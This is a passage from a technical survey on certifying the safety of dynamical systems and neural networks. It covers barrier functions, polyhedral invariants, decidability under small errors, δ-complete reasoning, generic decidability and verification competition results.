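Tabbara and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating with whole cells. They simulate the centre of a cell and use a limit on how quickly the rule can drive states apart to enclose every state the rest of the cell could reach. For the cell from 0.495 to 0.525, the strongest push gives an enclosure from 0.49 to 0.55. This overlaps the next cell out, whose own enclosure reaches further, and so on up to the edge of the permitted region. The method therefore labels none of these cells safe. It then splits the cells it could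 not classify. They tested the method on systems with up to five state variables. For five variables, a uniform grid with 100 divisions per variable would have 10 billion cells.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions as certificates

An invariant set can serve as a certificate of safety if it contains every starting state and no unsafe state. It does not have to be maximal. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, observes that for every safe system, the set of all reachable states is such a set. This does not help much in practice, because checking that no run leaves a set may require computing reachable states.

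For differential equations, a barrier function avoids that computation. It is a differentiable function β of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- β is at least 0 at every starting state.
- β is at most 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever β is exactly 0, the system's motion makes it increase.

A run can become unsafe only if β falls to 0 and does not rise again, which the last condition rules out.

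Suppose water flows into a tank at 6 litres per minute while a drain removes a tenth of the contents per minute, so the volume h in litres satisfies h′ = 6 − h/10. The tank starts with at most 50 litres and overflows above 100. Let β = 80 − h, which is at least 30 at the start and negative above 100 litres. When β is 0, the tank holds 80 litres and the volume is falling by 2 litres per minute, so β is rising and cannot become negative. This proves that the tank never overflows, without solving the differential equation.

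If the system has inputs, a control barrier function requires only that some allowed input makes β increase where it is 0.

Some safe systems have no barrier function. For example, the level in a sealed tank never changes, whatever it is. If the tank holds 50 litres, the set that contains only the level 50 is invariant, which proves the tank is safe. A barrier function β would be at least 0 at 50 litres and at most 0 above 100, so it would be 0 at some level in between. β would have to increase there, but it can't because the level doesn't change.

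Ratschan proved that a barrier function exists if the system is robustly safe, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets do not overlap, even at their edges. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when its velocity is off by up to some small fixed amount at every moment. The sealed tank is not robustly safe because a constant leak into it, however small, would eventually make it overflow. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives another example, x′ = xu with the requirement that x is never negative. With u = 1, a run from 0 stays at 0, but any downward push makes x negative.

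Ratschan's proof starts with the set of states that the system can reach despite such errors. An exact run can cross the boundary of this set only once, when it enters. For a state near the boundary, β is the time since its run crossed or, if the run has not crossed yet, the negative of the time until it does. β increases at rate 1 along every run, and slight smoothing makes it differentiable. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) extends the result to unbounded safe regions and to systems in which several runs can start from the same state.

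### Safe systems without a certificate

If a program can simulate each system in a class exactly but reachability is undecidable, as for piecewise-affine maps in the plane, no single certificate format can prove exact safety, without a margin for error, for every safe system in the class. A format here is a program C that reads a system and a finite text, always stops, and accepts only if the system is safe. If every safe system had a text that C accepts, one could decide safety by alternating between simulating the system and running C on one text after another. So some safe systems have no such text, and there must be infinitely many of them, because one could add a finite number of exceptions to C by hand.

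The argument holds whether the texts describe polytopes, barrier functions with rational coefficients, or formal proofs in a system that never proves a false safety claim. It also holds for two formats combined, since a program that accepts both defines another format. Every safe system has a reachable set, but this does not contradict the argument, because no program that always stops can check all such sets.

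In *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, Monniaux (2026) constructs safe programs that have no polyhedral invariant to certify their safety. A polyhedral invariant assigns each program location a polyhedron, which is a region described by finitely many linear inequalities. Programmers have used software to search for such invariants since the 1970s.

Monniaux starts with a two-counter machine and adds a clock t and a number y equal to t(t + 1)/2, which runs through 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. After each step of the machine, the program copies t and y into t′ and y′, then rewinds the copies by repeatedly subtracting t′ from y′ and then 1 from t′. The program enters its unsafe state if t′ is 0 and y′ is negative.

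This never happens, because the copies always rewind to exactly 0. The equations y = t(t + 1)/2 and y′ = t′(t′ + 1)/2 prove it, whatever the machine does. But if the machine runs for ever, no polyhedral invariant can prove it:

- Some location's polyhedron would have to contain points (t′, y′) from the list (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6), (4, 10), … with ever larger values of t′.
- A polyhedron that contains such points also contains an endless straight ray along which t′ grows.
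- Along the ray, y′ grows only in proportion to t′, so the ray eventually falls below the curve t′(t′ + 1)/2.
- Rewinding from a point below the curve leads to the unsafe state. From (8, 21), for example, where the curve is at 36, it leads to t′ = 0 and y′ = −15.

If the machine halts, the run is finite, and Monniaux shows how to build a polyhedral invariant around it. Such an invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether a program has one. This holds even for programs with six numeric variables, but the question is open for two to five.

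The same thing can happen in a system with a single linear rule. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rotation of the plane by about 63.4 degrees. A run from (1, 0) never returns to the same point and comes arbitrarily close to every point on the unit circle. The whole plane is the only finite union of polyhedra that is invariant and contains this run. The unit circle is also an invariant set containing the run, and its equation x² + y² = 1 proves that the run never reaches (2, 0).

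Whether an algorithm can decide if a certificate exists depends on the kind of certificate and the class of systems. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that the existence of an invariant made of finitely many polyhedra is undecidable if either of two linear rules can apply at each step. With only one rule, the problem is decidable if the union of the polyhedra must include its boundary. An algorithm can also decide whether a program has an invariant made of single polyhedra with at most a given number of sides, even if the program's rules are polynomials.

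Polynomial inequalities can describe many more sets, including the circle. According to *Semialgebraic Invariant Synthesis for the Kannan-Lipton Orbit Problem* (2017), they can describe an invariant for almost every system that has one linear rule and never reaches a given target point. The exceptions have another kind of certificate. Kannan and Lipton's algorithm decides reachability for all these systems, so a record of its calculation proves that the target is unreachable.

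## What changes when small errors are tolerated

The undecidability proofs store a whole tape or counter in one exact number, but no physical quantity or computer variable has unlimited precision. Many people who verify systems therefore suspect that undecidability disappears once a model includes realistic noise. Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, call this a folklore conjecture and note that there is no agreed definition of realistic noise. The conjecture holds under some definitions of noise but not others.

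### How fast an error grows

When a network stores a tape as a number in base 4, each symbol it removes multiplies any error in that number by 4. An error of one millionth grows to about 0.26 after nine removals, which is more than the gap of 1/4 between words that begin with 0 and words that begin with 1. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, enough for 26 tape symbols.

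The hybrid automaton proof has the same weakness, because the clock values that stand for counts of 20 and 21 differ by only about one millionth.

If the state has to stay in a bounded region, no encoding can protect every tape from small errors. Infinitely many points in such a region must include some that are arbitrarily close together, as Blanc and Bournez (2023) point out in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*. Encoding tapes as whole numbers keeps different tapes at least 1 apart, but lets the state grow without limit. Bournez and Campagnolo cite a 2007 proof that polynomial differential equations can simulate any Turing machine with this kind of encoding, despite small errors in the starting state and in the equations. Small errors therefore threaten the undecidability proofs only for systems with a bounded state.

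Bounded random noise can remove nearly all the computing power of analogue models. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that it reduces a large class of discrete-time analogue models to the power of finite automata.

### Robust systems

For a rule f and a number ε > 0, the perturbed system allows every run in which each x(k+1) lies within ε of f(x(k)). The errors can differ from step to step, and they can all be in the worst direction. An error of zero is allowed, so perturbation only adds runs.

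A target is reachable under arbitrarily small errors if, for every ε > 0, some run with errors of at most ε reaches it. A reachability question is robust if allowing arbitrarily small errors does not change its answer. A system is robust if all its reachability questions are.

For the rule f(x) = x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1, the exact run starting at 1 is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

- It never reaches 0. But with errors of up to ε, the state can jump to 0 as soon as it is below 2ε, so this question is not robust.
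- It never reaches −0.5 either, and errors below 0.1 do not change that. If x is at least −0.2, then x/2 is at least −0.1, and the next state is above −0.2. This question is robust.

### An algorithm for robust questions

Martin Fränzle proved in 1999 that safety is decidable for robust systems in a bounded region. Asarin and Bouajjani proved a similar result in 2001 for several classes, including piecewise-affine maps. Blanc and Bournez extended it to every rule on a closed box, provided that a computer can evaluate the rule exactly on rational numbers and that the rule stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A ReLU network with rational weights meets these conditions if it maps a closed box into itself.

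The algorithm runs two procedures in alternation. One simulates the exact system and stops if the run reaches the target. The other tries to prove that the target is unreachable even with errors:

1. Choose a small δ and cover the region with finitely many balls of radius δ.
2. Draw an arrow from one ball to another if some point of the second lies within (L + 1)δ of f(c), where c is the centre of the first.
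3. Search for a path of arrows from a ball that contains the start to a ball that contains the target. If there is none, the target is unreachable. Otherwise halve δ and try again.

The distance in step 2 is Lδ + δ. The first term is needed because the state may be anywhere in the first ball, and the second allows for the error. Every run with errors below δ therefore follows the arrows, so if there is no path, no such run reaches the target.

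The search also eventually succeeds if no run with errors up to some ε can reach the target. Each step along an arrow differs from the exact rule by less than (2L + 2)δ. Once δ is below ε/(2L + 2), every path of arrows corresponds to a run with errors below ε, so no path leads to the target.

For the halving rule, L is 1/2. Let δ be 0.1, with balls centred at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on. An arrow leads from centre c to every centre less than 0.25 from c/2. Starting from the ball around 1, the search reaches no ball lower than the one around −0.3, because the next centre, −0.4, is exactly 0.25 from −0.15, which is half of −0.3. No run with errors below 0.1 falls below −0.4, so −0.5 is unreachable. If the target is 0, there is a path for every δ but the exact run never reaches it, so both procedures run for ever.

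A question is robust exactly when one of the two procedures stops, so reachability is decidable for robust systems. The networks that simulate a universal Turing machine therefore cannot be robust, because running the two procedures on them would then solve the halting problem.

The union of the balls that the search can reach is also a certificate, because it contains the start but not the target, and the system cannot leave it even with small errors. No single certificate format covers every safe piecewise-affine map in the plane, but finite unions of balls are enough for every robustly safe question.

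Whether a system can reach a target remains undecidable in general under arbitrarily small errors. Asarin and Bouajjani showed how to turn any Turing machine into another that, under such errors, accepts exactly the inputs that the original does not accept. Here an error may change symbols far from the machine's head, much as rounding changes the distant digits of a stored tape. With these errors, an algorithm can confirm every safe case but may run for ever on an unsafe one, the reverse of what happens without errors.

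### The cost of precision

The number of balls depends on how small the errors must be. With a spacing of 2^(−20), about one millionth, there are around 10^12 balls for two state variables and around 10^36 for six. If the rule stretches distances by up to 4, the balls must also be a tenth the size of the errors.

Suppose that errors of up to 2^(−p(n)) change no answer, where n is the number of digits needed to write the start and the target, and p is a polynomial. Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability is then in PSPACE if the rule can be computed in polynomial time. The graph is exponentially large, but an algorithm can search it without storing it. To check whether a path of at most 2^t arrows leads from A to B, the algorithm tries every ball C as a halfway point. It checks for a path from A to C in the same way, then reuses the same memory to check for one from C to B. Each nested check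 halves the maximum path length, so the algorithm stores only about t balls at a time.

Polynomial memory is also the best bound one can expect. About q(n) digits are enough to encode the configuration of a Turing machine that uses q(n) tape cells, so a piecewise-affine map can simulate the machine and still tolerate errors of about 2^(−q(n)). Every problem in PSPACE therefore reduces to reachability for some such map.

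Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that reachability is PSPACE-complete for further classes of systems under additional conditions. One class has rational states, and two others have real states, one in discrete time and one in continuous time. A program cannot read a real number in full, so for the classes with real states Blanc uses a version of PSPACE in which the program can request approximations to any accuracy it needs.

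Blanc and Bournez also consider limits on the length of a run. If a polynomial limit leaves all the answers unchanged, reachability is in P.

### Answers with a fixed tolerance

The algorithm for robust systems may never stop on a question that is not robust. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives an algorithm that always stops, because the user fixes a tolerance δ in advance and accepts a less informative answer when the margin is small.

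Their algorithm takes statements about real numbers, built from conditions such as t > 0 with "and", "or", "for some x in this interval" and "for all x in this interval". The terms can contain any functions that a computer can approximate to any accuracy, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations. Strengthening a statement by δ means replacing every condition t > 0 with t > δ. The algorithm returns one of two answers:

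- "True" means that the statement is true.
- "δ-false" means that the strengthened statement is false.

If both answers are correct, the algorithm may return either. An answer of "true" guarantees that the original statement is true, but the statement may also be true when the answer is "δ-false".

The method turns the statement into one number, α, that measures its margin. It replaces "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, and "for all x" and "for some x" with a minimum and a maximum over the interval. If α is positive, the statement is true. No algorithm can always tell whether a number it can only approximate is positive, but the method can compute α to within δ/4 and compare the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then α is at least δ/4 and the statement is true. Otherwise α is below δ, so the strengthened statement is false.

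A tank that starts with 50 litres, receives 6 litres per minute and drains a tenth of its contents per minute holds 60 − 10e^(−t/10) litres after t minutes. The statement "the volume stays below 60 litres for the first hour" is true with a margin of 10e^(−6), about 0.025 litres. With δ = 0.2, the computed margin is below 0.1, so the answer is "δ-false". With δ = 0.02, it is above 0.01, so the answer is "true". If the statement covered all future times, the margin would shrink to 0, and no tolerance would be small enough to give the answer "true".

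Gao and colleagues show that both the tolerance and the bounded intervals are necessary. In a version of their argument, each program has a number a, which is 2^(−k) if the program halts after k steps and 0 if it never halts. A computer can approximate a to any accuracy by running the program long enough, but deciding whether a is exactly 0 would solve the halting problem. A tolerance does not help if x is unbounded, because the equation ax = 1 has an exact solution whenever a is not 0, however small, and none if a is 0.

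Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) use this method in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* to check whether a hybrid automaton can become unsafe within a given number of jumps and a given time in each mode. The answer "safe" holds for the exact model. The answer "δ-unsafe" means that the automaton could become unsafe if every condition in its description were loosened by δ. They recommend treating such a system as unsafe, because a real machine will suffer disturbances of that kind. Neither answer covers what happens beyond these limits on jumps and time.

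Tolerating small errors makes these problems decidable, but they remain hard. Deciding whether a statement holds for some values in given intervals is NP-complete when the statement uses functions such as sine and exponential. With differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and this also holds for hybrid automata with a bounded number of jumps. The hardness does not depend on fine numerical distinctions, because the NP-hardness proof represents "true" as x > 0 and "false" as x < −1, which any tolerance below 1/2 keeps distinct. The difficulty comes from choosing among exponentially many combinations of these truth values.

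These results also assume that each term in the statement is easy to evaluate. Gao, Avigad and Clarke exclude terms that repeatedly apply a function to its own output, because evaluating them can take exponential time. The complexity bounds therefore don't automatically extend to a network that runs over a long horizon.

dReach, a program by Gao, Kong and colleagues, took 2.8 seconds to show that a quadcopter model with four modes and three jumps could not reach a specified target. It took 135 seconds to find a run with 23 jumps in a model of heart rhythm. But it did not finish in reasonable time on one system with only three variables, which another program, Flow*, handled efficiently.

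### Proofs without an explicit tolerance

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) do not use δ in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*. They work in differential dynamic logic, a language with proof rules for statements about hybrid systems. In this logic, they write a system as a program made of assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. A reachability statement is true when some run of the program ends in a state with a given property.

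In the robust version of this logic, claims may contain only strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions only non-strict ones such as x ≥ 0. A controller that tests whether x equals 5 must instead test something like 4.9 < x < 5.1. If a claim written this way is true in some state, it is also true in all states close enough to it, so the user does not have to specify a margin.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that every true reachability statement in this restricted logic has a proof. The margin lets them replace each infinite part of the problem with something finite:

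- If some real number satisfies a claim, so does a nearby rational number, and a proof can write that number down.
- If a loop can reach the target from every state in a closed, bounded range, then a single limit on the number of repetitions works for the whole range.
- A proof can replace a differential equation with small discrete steps, provided that the accumulated error is smaller than the margin.

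The rest is ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, which is decidable. A computer can therefore confirm any true reachability statement by searching for its proof.

This does not give a method for deciding safety, because the search for a proof of reachability never ends if the target is unreachable. Safety means that every run ends in a safe state, and the logic allows statements about every run only for programs without loops and for motion within bounded time and space.

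Abou El Wafa and Platzer give a short argument for excluding loops. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then adds 1 any number of times. The claim that some property holds after every run is then a claim about all whole numbers. By a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich, no algorithm can confirm every true claim of this kind. (The search with balls doesn't apply here because x can grow without limit.)

Abou El Wafa and Platzer also identify a decidable case, in which all the variables have bounded ranges and either the statement or its robust negation is true. The robust negation reverses the statement's strict inequalities, so that x > 0 becomes x < 0. In this case, a computer can search for proofs of both the statement and its robust negation until it finds one. At x = 0, neither x > 0 nor x < 0 is true, so both searches would run forever. They acknowledge that it is generally difficult to know whether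 a given statement avoids this problem.

### Undecidability that survives small errors

Another definition of robustness leaves reachability undecidable. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin ignore any run that succeeds only with perfect timing. A run counts only if it belongs to a tube, a set that also contains every run with the same events at nearly the same times. They proved that reachability remains undecidable for rectangular automata under this definition, even if all the intervals in the automaton's description exclude their endpoints, so that the automaton can never test for equality.

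Their proof simulates a two-counter machine, but it represents a counter value by two events inside a permitted range instead of by one exact clock value. Suppose the events happen at times d₁ and d₂ after a marker. If the machine adds 1 to the counter, the next two events must fall between d₁/2 and d₂/2 after the next marker. If it subtracts 1, they must fall between 2d₁ and 2d₂. One possible run is:

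| Instruction | Counter | Permitted range | Times of the two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.33 and 0.42 |
| Add 1 | 2 | 0.165 to 0.21 | 0.18 and 0.2 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 0.36 to 0.4 | 0.37 and 0.39 |

The automaton can enforce such ranges without exact speeds. To check the lower limit when adding 1, it starts a variable above 0 and raises it at a speed of more than 1 for a time d₁, so the variable ends above d₁. The variable then falls at a speed of less than 2 and must drop below 0 before the next event, so that event comes more than d₁/2 after the fall begins.

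Every event in the table can shift slightly and still fall within its range. Because time is continuous, two more events always fit between the last two, so the simulation can continue for any number of steps. The machine halts exactly when a whole tube of runs reaches the halting mode.

This does not contradict the decidability results, because the two definitions change the set of runs in opposite ways. In the perturbed systems of Fränzle and of Asarin and Bouajjani, errors add runs, and a robustly safe system is still safe with those runs included. Henzinger and Raskin instead discard runs that depend on perfect timing, but the remaining runs can still need extremely fine timing. In the table, the gap between the two events shrinks from 0.3 to 0.02. A halting run is finite, so some tolerance is small enough for it, but no single tolerance is small enough for all machines. Henzinger and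 Raskin note that a fixed limit on precision leads to decidability in many cases.

Random errors do not always make these problems easier either. Bournez and Campagnolo report that Asarin and Collins showed in 2005 that Turing machines with small random noise can express every problem in the class Π⁰₂. This class includes the question of whether a program halts on every input, which is harder than the halting problem.

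For iterated networks, the effect of tolerating errors depends on where they are allowed. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's undecidability result for estimating a network's lowest output allows an error only in the final answer, and every step of the network is exact. Their width-6 result for smooth activation functions concerns a version of the problem that tolerates small errors, which is still NP-complete when the horizon is given in unary.

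### Recognising a robust system

No algorithm can tell in every case whether a reachability question is robust. Errors only add runs, so if a question is not robust, the exact system cannot reach the target. If the question is robust, the search with balls and the simulation together decide it. An algorithm that recognised robust questions would therefore decide reachability for every system the search applies to. These systems include piecewise-affine maps that simulate Turing machines, for which reachability is undecidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke use the same reasoning to show that if no algorithm can decide the truth of every statement in a class, then no algorithm can decide whether each statement in that class is robust to a given δ.

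An engineer doesn't need to know beforehand whether a question is robust. If either procedure stops, its answer is correct for the exact system. But if neither has stopped after a week, the engineer cannot tell whether the margin is too small for the current balls or there is no margin.

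## What hardness for a class says about one system

Undecidability and NP-hardness are facts about infinite families of questions. An engineer usually has one question, such as whether a particular controller can ever let a particular tank overflow. It is tempting to reason that if no algorithm handles every system in a class, then some system in the class must be impossible to certify. This confuses two claims:

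- For every algorithm, there is a system that it fails to settle.
- There is a system that every algorithm fails to settle.

The hardness proofs establish only the first claim. Turing's argument, for example, turns any proposed halting checker H into a program D that H gets wrong, but a different checker can still be right about D.

### One question with an unknown answer

Whether a single system is safe is never undecidable in the formal sense, because either the program that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" answers correctly. Similarly, a program can store the answers to any finite list of questions and look them up, so NP-hardness alone does not imply a minimum time for verifying one particular network.

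But we may not know which of the two short programs is right. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and enters its unsafe state if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so certifying the program means proving the conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this example and describes the conjecture as open in November 2026. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by 2013 without finding an exception, but no amount of testing can show that the program is safe.

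Neural networks can have the same problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's construction turns the Goldbach program into a ReLU network at most four neurons wide. From the state that encodes a blank tape, the network enters its target box if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Nobody therefore knows whether the network is safe, even though all its weights could be written down.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle the matter and serve as a certificate. For some programs, the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to provide a certificate. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever. If the axioms of standard set theory are consistent, they can't be used to prove that it does. Stronger axioms could supply a proof, but the certificate would be only as trustworthy as those axioms.

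One can always write a checker that accepts one chosen system without evidence. If the system is safe, this checker is sound. But knowing that it is sound requires already knowing that the system is safe, so the checker's acceptance is useless as a certificate.

### One system with many starting states

Even when the system is fixed, there can be many questions, one for each starting state. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's universal network can run every program, and it takes the program as part of its starting state. The following problem is therefore undecidable even though the network is fixed.

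Input: a starting state.

Question: does the universal network's run from this state enter the target box?

| What stays fixed | What the input specifies | Can the problem be undecidable? |
|---|---|---|
| System, target and starting state | Nothing | No |
| System and target | One of finitely many starting states | No |
| System and target | Any rational starting state | Yes |
| Nothing | System, target and starting state | Yes |

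Therefore, no algorithm can determine exactly which starting states of the universal network are safe. Some can still be easy to certify, such as those that encode programs without a halting instruction. A safety claim is usually about every state in one given box, and such a claim is also a single question.

Whether undecidability matters for a particular machine thus depends on how much of its behaviour comes from outside. A tank controller reads a level and a flow, while a general-purpose computer runs whatever program its user loads. A guarantee for every use of the computer therefore has to cover every program.

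### How common hard instances are

An algorithm may settle almost all instances of an undecidable problem. A problem is generically decidable if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer, though it may sometimes give none, and the share of instances of size n that it settles approaches 100% as n grows.

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that the halting problem is generically decidable for one standard kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape has a left end and is infinite to the right. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it moves left from there, it falls off the tape, which ends the run but does not count as halting. The size n is the number of internal states, and all machines with n states are equally likely.

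As long as a random machine with a million states keeps entering new states, each step follows a rule it has not used before, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. Half of all such machines fall off the tape at the first step, and about 92% do so within 100 steps. In those 100 steps, fewer than 1% return to an earlier state, and about 0.0015% halt. A random walk of this kind eventually falls off with probability 1, so the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The algorithm simulates the machine until it halts, falls off or repeats a state, and fails to give an answer only if a state repeats.

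Almost all of these machines are easy to settle because they crash almost immediately. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that their proof depends on the machine model and does not work if the tape is infinite in both directions.

For some programming languages, the result is false. Suppose that every string of bits is a program and that the computer ignores everything after an end marker. (Strings without a marker stop at once.) If a program is 1,000 bits long, including its marker, then a fixed share, 2^(−1000), of all strings of any greater length are copies of it followed by ignored bits. An algorithm that settled a share of strings approaching 100% as length increased would have to settle some of these copies. Running the algorithm on all copies of any program in parallel until it settled one would then decide whether that program halts. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

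Hard instances also cannot become rare too quickly as instance size grows. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that, for any model of Turing machine, no algorithm for the halting problem settles a share of instances that approaches 100% exponentially fast.

Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the programs whose status was known, a test run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe one.

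All these results concern programs drawn at random, but people do not choose programs or train networks that way. It is an empirical question how often hard instances occur among the systems people want to certify.

### The record of solvers

The most extensive evidence for neural networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs. For each question, a program must either prove that no allowed input produces a bad output or find one that does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition used 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which were supposed to total at most six hours.

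The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular questions (95%) and 606 of the 749 extended ones (81%). Another entrant, NNV, settled only 41% of the regular questions. A single benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, safeNLP, accounted for 1,080 of the regular questions. Without those questions, α,β-CROWN settled 92% of the regular ones.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Time limit |
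|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 116 seconds each |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 20 seconds each |
| VGGNet16 (photos) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 6 hours in total |
| TinyImageNet (photos) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 100 seconds each |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 100 seconds each |
| ViT (photos, small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 100 seconds each |

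When Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, each question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three programs settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. For 47 of the questions, they found an input that violates the required property.

Three programs also answered every question in a benchmark called SAT ReLU. Its networks represent random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, using much the same encoding as the NP-hardness proof. This shows that an instance can be solvable in practice even if it has the form used in a hardness proof. The result is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how the time grows as formulas get larger.

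These shares are not estimates for networks in general. The CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude questions that a simple method could settle, which lowers the scores. But designers often simplify networks to suit the verification programs. They gave the transformers few layers and attention heads, and replaced the main part of YOLO, an object detector, with a much smaller network. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow only one pixel to change.

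Some of the answers are also wrong. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains 50 questions, each with a planted bad input that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found a bad input in all 50 cases, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the networks as safe, and CORA 18. Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs or make rounding errors. Kaulen and colleagues therefore set a long-term goal of requiring programs to supply a proof whenever they report that a network is safe.

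Rounding also affects what counts as a bad input. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that produced a bad output on one machine but not on another. For the July 2026 edition, they specified a reference environment for running each proposed input. An input still had to satisfy the original conditions exactly to disprove another program's "safe" result.

That edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The time limits averaged just under two and a half minutes. α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

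Developers in the competition can see most of the material beforehand and tune their programs to it. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested the performance a user gets without such tuning. They ran several programs on 79 image classifiers, 38 for the CIFAR photo collection and 41 for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

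No solver was best on every instance. The same was true of the 2022 competition, where nnenum settled many instances that another solver, PeregriNN, did not, and vice versa. So an instance may be hard for one solver and easy for another, and running several in parallel can settle more instances than running only the best one.

### Why unstable neurons matter more than size

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but only 62.5% of the questions about transformers with around 70,000 parameters. These networks have different kinds of layers, but size is a poor guide to difficulty even among ReLU networks. The number of unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, is a better guide.

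To find them, a verification program computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value z that each neuron receives. Suppose that

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

and that both inputs are normally 0.5. If each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, z lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The neuron is always on, so its output is simply z. If each input can vary by 0.4, z lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and the neuron is unstable. The same network can therefore be easy to verify for a small box and hard for a large one.

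A stable neuron adds only a linear equation to the problem. An unstable neuron requires a choice. In a mixed-integer linear program, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 represents this choice, and the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua and y ≤ z − L(1 − a).

These conditions force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. If only 20 of a network's 300 ReLUs are unstable, the network has at most 2^20 cases, about a million, instead of 2^300.

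The best programs try to avoid checking every case separately. Kaulen and colleagues observe that these programs have converged on combining linear bounds with branching. For each unstable neuron, the program first replaces the ReLU with a region between straight lines. With L = −0.2 and U = 2.2, the upper line rises from 0 at z = −0.2 to 2.2 at z = 2.2. At z = 0, it allows any output up to about 0.18, although the true output is 0. The bounds get looser with each layer, but if they still exclude every bad output, the network is safe and the program can stop. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each.

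Every stable neuron keeps its exact linear rule, so it causes no such looseness and needs no branching. Adding stable neurons therefore takes little extra computation, while each added unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

One of the 2025 benchmarks, Relusplitter, tests this more directly. Its software rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, one stable neuron can output z. The expression

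max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2

also equals z but uses two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the 220 questions in this benchmark, and PyRAT, another entrant, settled 35%. On the original ACAS Xu questions, one of the sources for Relusplitter, both programs settled over 99%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark draws on several sources and includes some of the original networks alongside the rewritten ones.

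The number of unstable neurons limits the number of cases, but a program may not have to examine them all. In the networks that the NP-hardness proof builds from formulas, essentially every ReLU is unstable. A network for 100 variables in the SAT ReLU benchmark has at least 300 neurons, yet three programs settled every question in the benchmark. One of them, NeuralSAT, rules out many cases at once using conflict-driven clause learning, the search method of standard satisfiability solvers.

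### Adding noise to the weights

Perhaps hard networks depend on exact coincidences between their weights, which small random changes would destroy. This happens with the simplex method for linear programs. The method takes exponential time on some programs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that, for any starting program, a version of it takes polynomial time on average after adding a little random noise to the numbers. This approach is called smoothed analysis.

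*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (July 2026) gives a negative answer for networks. In its noise model, an opponent chooses the network, and then every weight and bias q independently becomes

q + σZ,

where Z is a standard normal random number and σ sets the noise level. The new value is rounded to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the length in bits of the longest number in the input, and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the limit on the output do not change. The verifier knows the noisy weights exactly, unlike in Wurm's problem, where it has to cover every weight in an interval.

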